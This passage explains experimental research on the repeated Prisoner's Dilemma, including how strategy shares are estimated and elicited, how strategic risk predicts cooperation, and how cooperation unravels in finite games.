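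For example, suppose β = 0.95 and a subject plays C, C, D, C against the opponent in the table above. The probability of these choices is 0.81 under tit-for-tat, 0.04 under either always-cooperate or grim trigger, and about 0.0001 under always-defect. If the four strategies were equally common, there would be a 90% chance that the subject was playing tit-for-tat. If both players had cooperated throughout, the three cooperative strategies would be equally likely. Because the method combines all of a subject's games, a single game in which the subject punishes an opponent can determine how the method classifies dozens of games without a defection.

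Dal Bó and Fréchette used only games that began after 110 rounds of play, when behaviour was more likely to have settled. They estimated the following shares, in per cent.

| Points for mutual cooperation | δ | Always-defect | Always-cooperate | Grim trigger | Tit-for-tat | Other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 92 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| 40 | 1/2 | 78 | 8 | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 53 | 7 | 0 | 38 | 2 |
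| 32 | 3/4 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 35 | 0 |
| 40 | 3/4 | 11 | 30 | 27 | 33 | 0 |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0 | 8 | 12 | 56 | 24 |

Always-defect and tit-for-tat alone can account for 80% of the data. The estimates for grim trigger are too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

The split among cooperative strategies also depends on which candidates are on the list. When other researchers estimated the shares from the same experiment with eleven candidates, the share of always-defect changed by at most four percentage points in any treatment. But with 40 points and δ = 3/4, always-cooperate fell from 30% to 0, grim trigger from 27% to 4% and tit-for-tat from 33% to 21%. More than half of the subjects were now assigned to other strategies. If the list omits a popular strategy, most of its share goes to the most similar candidate on the list.

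In 15 of the 17 treatments compared in Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, always-defect, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together make up the majority of strategies. One of these treatments, from an experiment by Anna Dreber and colleagues, had the payoffs used here (up to a change of scale) and δ = 3/4. The estimated shares for its 22 subjects were 40% tit-for-tat, 30% always-defect, 21% grim trigger and 9% a version of tit-for-tat that opens with D. Tit-for-tat, the most common strategy, is not subgame perfect at that δ.

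### Asking for the whole strategy

Experimenters can avoid inferring strategies from play by having subjects submit a complete plan. Robert Axelrod did this in 1980 with tournaments whose entrants, many of them game theorists, submitted strategies for the Prisoner's Dilemma. But a tournament shows which strategies score well, not which ones people use. Ordinary subjects may not think in complete plans or be able to express what they do, and asking them for a plan may change how they play.

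In *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019) collected both plans and round-by-round choices from the same subjects, so they could check the statistical method against the plans. The estimates generally matched the strategies the subjects had chosen, as long as the list of candidates included every popular one.

The survey reports shares from an earlier version of this work. The table lists them, in per cent, beside the estimates from the 2011 experiment with eleven candidate strategies.

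| Points for mutual cooperation | δ | Always-defect: estimated / elicited | Grim trigger: estimated / elicited | Tit-for-tat: estimated / elicited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 91 / 53 | 0 / 6 | 7 / 5 |
| 48 | 1/2 | 49 / 25 | 0 / 36 | 24 / 19 |
| 32 | 3/4 | 66 / 47 | 0 / 10 | 23 / 10 |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0 / 12 | 2 / 35 | 55 / 30 |

The two sets of numbers come from different subjects, so the gaps between them may not be due to the method. In both, always-defect becomes less common as cooperation becomes more attractive. The largest gap is for grim trigger, which many subjects chose when asked but hardly appears in the estimates. This may be partly because grim trigger and tit-for-tat produce identical records in most short games.

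In *Constructing strategies in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma game* (Romero and Rosokha, 2018), subjects built strategies with very few restrictions on which pure strategies they could use. The design also allowed several long repeated games in one session, which gave strategies more chance to diverge.

Researchers also disagree about whether people follow pure strategies. Yves Breitmoser argues that a mixed strategy best describes most experienced subjects in 17 earlier treatments. Dal Bó and Fréchette reply that, leaving out the first few games of each session, five simple pure strategies perfectly fit 79% of play in games of more than two rounds. In *Mixed Strategies in the Indefinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023), Romero and Rosokha let subjects specify lotteries. Most did, but their strategies became less mixed over time and moved towards three pure strategies: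 tit-for-tat, grim trigger and always-defect.

### When experienced players cooperate

The theory of repeated games can be used to work out when cooperation can be an equilibrium, but not whether players will choose it. In the 2011 experiment, the lowest δ at which cooperation can be an equilibrium is 0.72, 0.40 or 0.08, depending on which of the three payoffs is used. The only treatment in which cooperation could not be an equilibrium was therefore the one with 32 points and δ = 1/2.

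Beginners hardly responded to whether cooperation was an equilibrium. In the opening round of their first game, 34% cooperated in the treatment where it was not an equilibrium, compared with 34% and 37% in two treatments where it was. With experience, opening-round cooperation fell to 6% where it was not an equilibrium. In the other five treatments together it rose only from 39% to 50%, and in eight of their fifteen sessions it was lower in the last repeated game than in the first. Dal Bó and Fréchette conclude that cooperation may have to be an equilibrium action to arise with experience, but that this is not sufficient.

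Their survey finds the same pattern in 15 papers with 2,415 subjects. In the opening round of the seventh repeated game, 49% of subjects cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium and 14% where it could not. Experiments in the 1970s and 1980s found only a weak effect of δ, which the survey attributes largely to subjects playing just one repeated game per treatment.

The equilibrium threshold does not depend on an exploited player's payoff, but that payoff matters a lot to a player who is unsure what the other will do. In one treatment in the survey, δ was 3/4 and the payoffs were equivalent to those used here, except that the exploited player got −7 instead of 0. The threshold was still 1/2, but cooperation was very low.

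Dal Bó and Fréchette therefore use a measure of strategic risk. Suppose a player thinks that the other will either play grim trigger or always defect. The size of the basin of attraction of always-defect is the probability of grim trigger at which the player is indifferent between the same two strategies. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection 0, let $g$ be the extra payoff from defecting against a cooperator and ℓ the loss from cooperating against a defector. When cooperation can be an equilibrium,

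$$\text{basin} = \frac{(1-\delta)\,\ell}{1-(1-\delta)(1+g-\ell)}.$$

Here $g$ and ℓ are both 1, so the formula reduces to (1 − δ)/δ, the probability found earlier when testing grim trigger. If cooperation can't be an equilibrium, the basin is 1. The table orders the six treatments by this measure.

| Points for mutual cooperation | δ | Lowest δ for cooperation | Basin of always-defect | Cooperation in opening rounds, all games |
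|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1/2 | 0.72 | 1 | 10% |
| 32 | 3/4 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 26% |
| 40 | 1/2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 19% |
| 48 | 1/2 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 39% |
| 40 | 3/4 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 61% |
| 48 | 3/4 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 85% |

Comparing two treatments shows why the basin is the better guide. With 48 points and δ = 1/2, δ is further above the threshold than with 40 points and δ = 3/4, but the basin is larger and subjects cooperated less.

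When the basin of attraction of always defect is smaller than 1/2, cooperation is "risk dominant", meaning that grim trigger is the better choice for someone who thinks the other player is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. In the equilibrium treatments where cooperation was risk dominant, it rose from 47% to 71% with experience, and in the others it fell from 31% to 22%. But risk dominance does not guarantee high cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette fitted a learning model to each subject and simulated up to 1,000 repeated games. Cooperation approached 100% with a basin of 0.16 but stayed around 40% with a basin of 0.38.

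The elicited strategies respond to risk as well. With 32 points for mutual cooperation, always-defect made up 47% of them at δ = 3/4, where cooperation is an equilibrium but not risk dominant. At δ = 0.9, where it is both, the share was 14%. (The survey notes that another index, the distance between δ and the lowest δ for risk dominance, predicts cooperation about as well. Existing experiments can't separate the two because they are so closely correlated.)

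Chance also affects what a group learns. According to Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, subjects are 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the first round if their previous partner did, and about 6 points more likely after a game of 15 rounds than after one of 5, although most subjects can correctly state the expected length of a game.

In *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel asked subjects what they expected the other player to do. The subjects' beliefs were generally accurate but varied substantially across subjects, so two people in the same game could reasonably choose different strategies.

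Uncertainty about the opponent does not fully explain why subjects depart from predicted play. When Duffy and colleagues removed it with their grim-trigger robots, subjects cooperated in the first round more than predicted, and more often when the game was likelier to continue. Some defected after having cooperated, perhaps because they expected the game to end soon. Others cooperated after having defected, which gains nothing because grim trigger never returns to cooperation after a defection. Subjects who scored higher on a measure of cognition made this second mistake less often.

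### How far cooperation unravels

Dal Bó, in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, found more cooperation in games that end at random than in finite games of the same expected length. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a known last round. Previous experiments gave conflicting evidence about whether people learn this. In some, players defected earlier as they gained experience, and in others they defected later.

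Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reanalysed data from five of those studies and ran a new experiment in which subjects played 20 or 30 repeated games of four or eight rounds. The "easy" payoffs were equivalent to those used here, except that the exploited player got −0.42 instead of 0. On the same scale, the "difficult" payoffs gave a lone defector 5 and an exploited player −1.83.

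They adapted the basin of always-defect to games with $H$ rounds, where its size is ℓ/(H − 1 + ℓ − g). They chose the payoffs so that the basin was the same size in two of the four treatments.

| Payoffs | Rounds | Basin | Round-one cooperation, games 1–15 | Round-one cooperation, games 16–30 | Last-round cooperation, games 16–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult | 4 | 1 | 29% | 20% | 3% |
| Difficult | 8 | 0.41 | 49% | 57% | 4% |
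| Easy | 4 | 0.41 | 49% | 45% | 4% |
| Easy | 8 | 0.19 | 80% | 88% | 3% |

Round-one cooperation rates did not differ significantly between the two treatments with equal basins, although one game was twice as long. This suggests that a longer game encourages cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, and not, as researchers have often assumed, because people find it hard to reason back through many rounds.

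Play in the last round converged to the one-shot equilibrium in every treatment, but in the easy eight-round game, play in the first round moved away from it. Embrey and colleagues attribute this partly to players learning to use threshold strategies. Beginners switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With experience they turn to threshold strategies, under which a player cooperates until a planned round or until someone defects, and defects from then on. In the easy eight-round game, the share of play that fits a threshold strategy rose from 57% in the first game to 89% in the last. This raises cooperation in early rounds because players make fewer accidental or experimental defections there.

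Learning about other players' thresholds has the opposite effect, because the best reply to someone who plans to defect from round seven on is to defect from round six on. This is one step of backward induction. Among pairs in the easy eight-round game who got past round one without a defection, the most common round for the first defection became earlier by only one round every ten repeated games. Averages over all rounds mix the two kinds of learning, which is why earlier studies seemed to contradict each other.

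Thirty games are too few to show where this process ends, so Embrey and colleagues estimated a learning model for each subject and simulated 1,000 games. In the easy eight-round game, round-one cooperation could remain above 80% even after long experience. By the thousandth game, cooperation fell to about 20% in round four, 9% in round five and 1% in round eight. In the other three treatments, cooperation soon fell below 10%. The payoffs account for most of the difference. When simulated subjects from the easy eight-round game faced the difficult payoffs but learned in the same way as before, cooperation fell below 10% within 50 games.

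Unravelling is slow in the easy game partly because players lose little by defecting a round or two later than they should, which fits Radner's idea that people accept slightly less than the best payoff. The results give less support to Kreps and colleagues' explanation that a few players who always reciprocate sustain cooperation. Leaving the most cooperative subjects out of the simulation sped up unravelling only a little, and players' beliefs changed a lot from game to game. Even the most cooperative subject in the experiment defected at least 34 times. Embrey and colleagues do not rule out that cooperation would eventually level off above zero in games as favourable to cooperation as the easy eight-round one.
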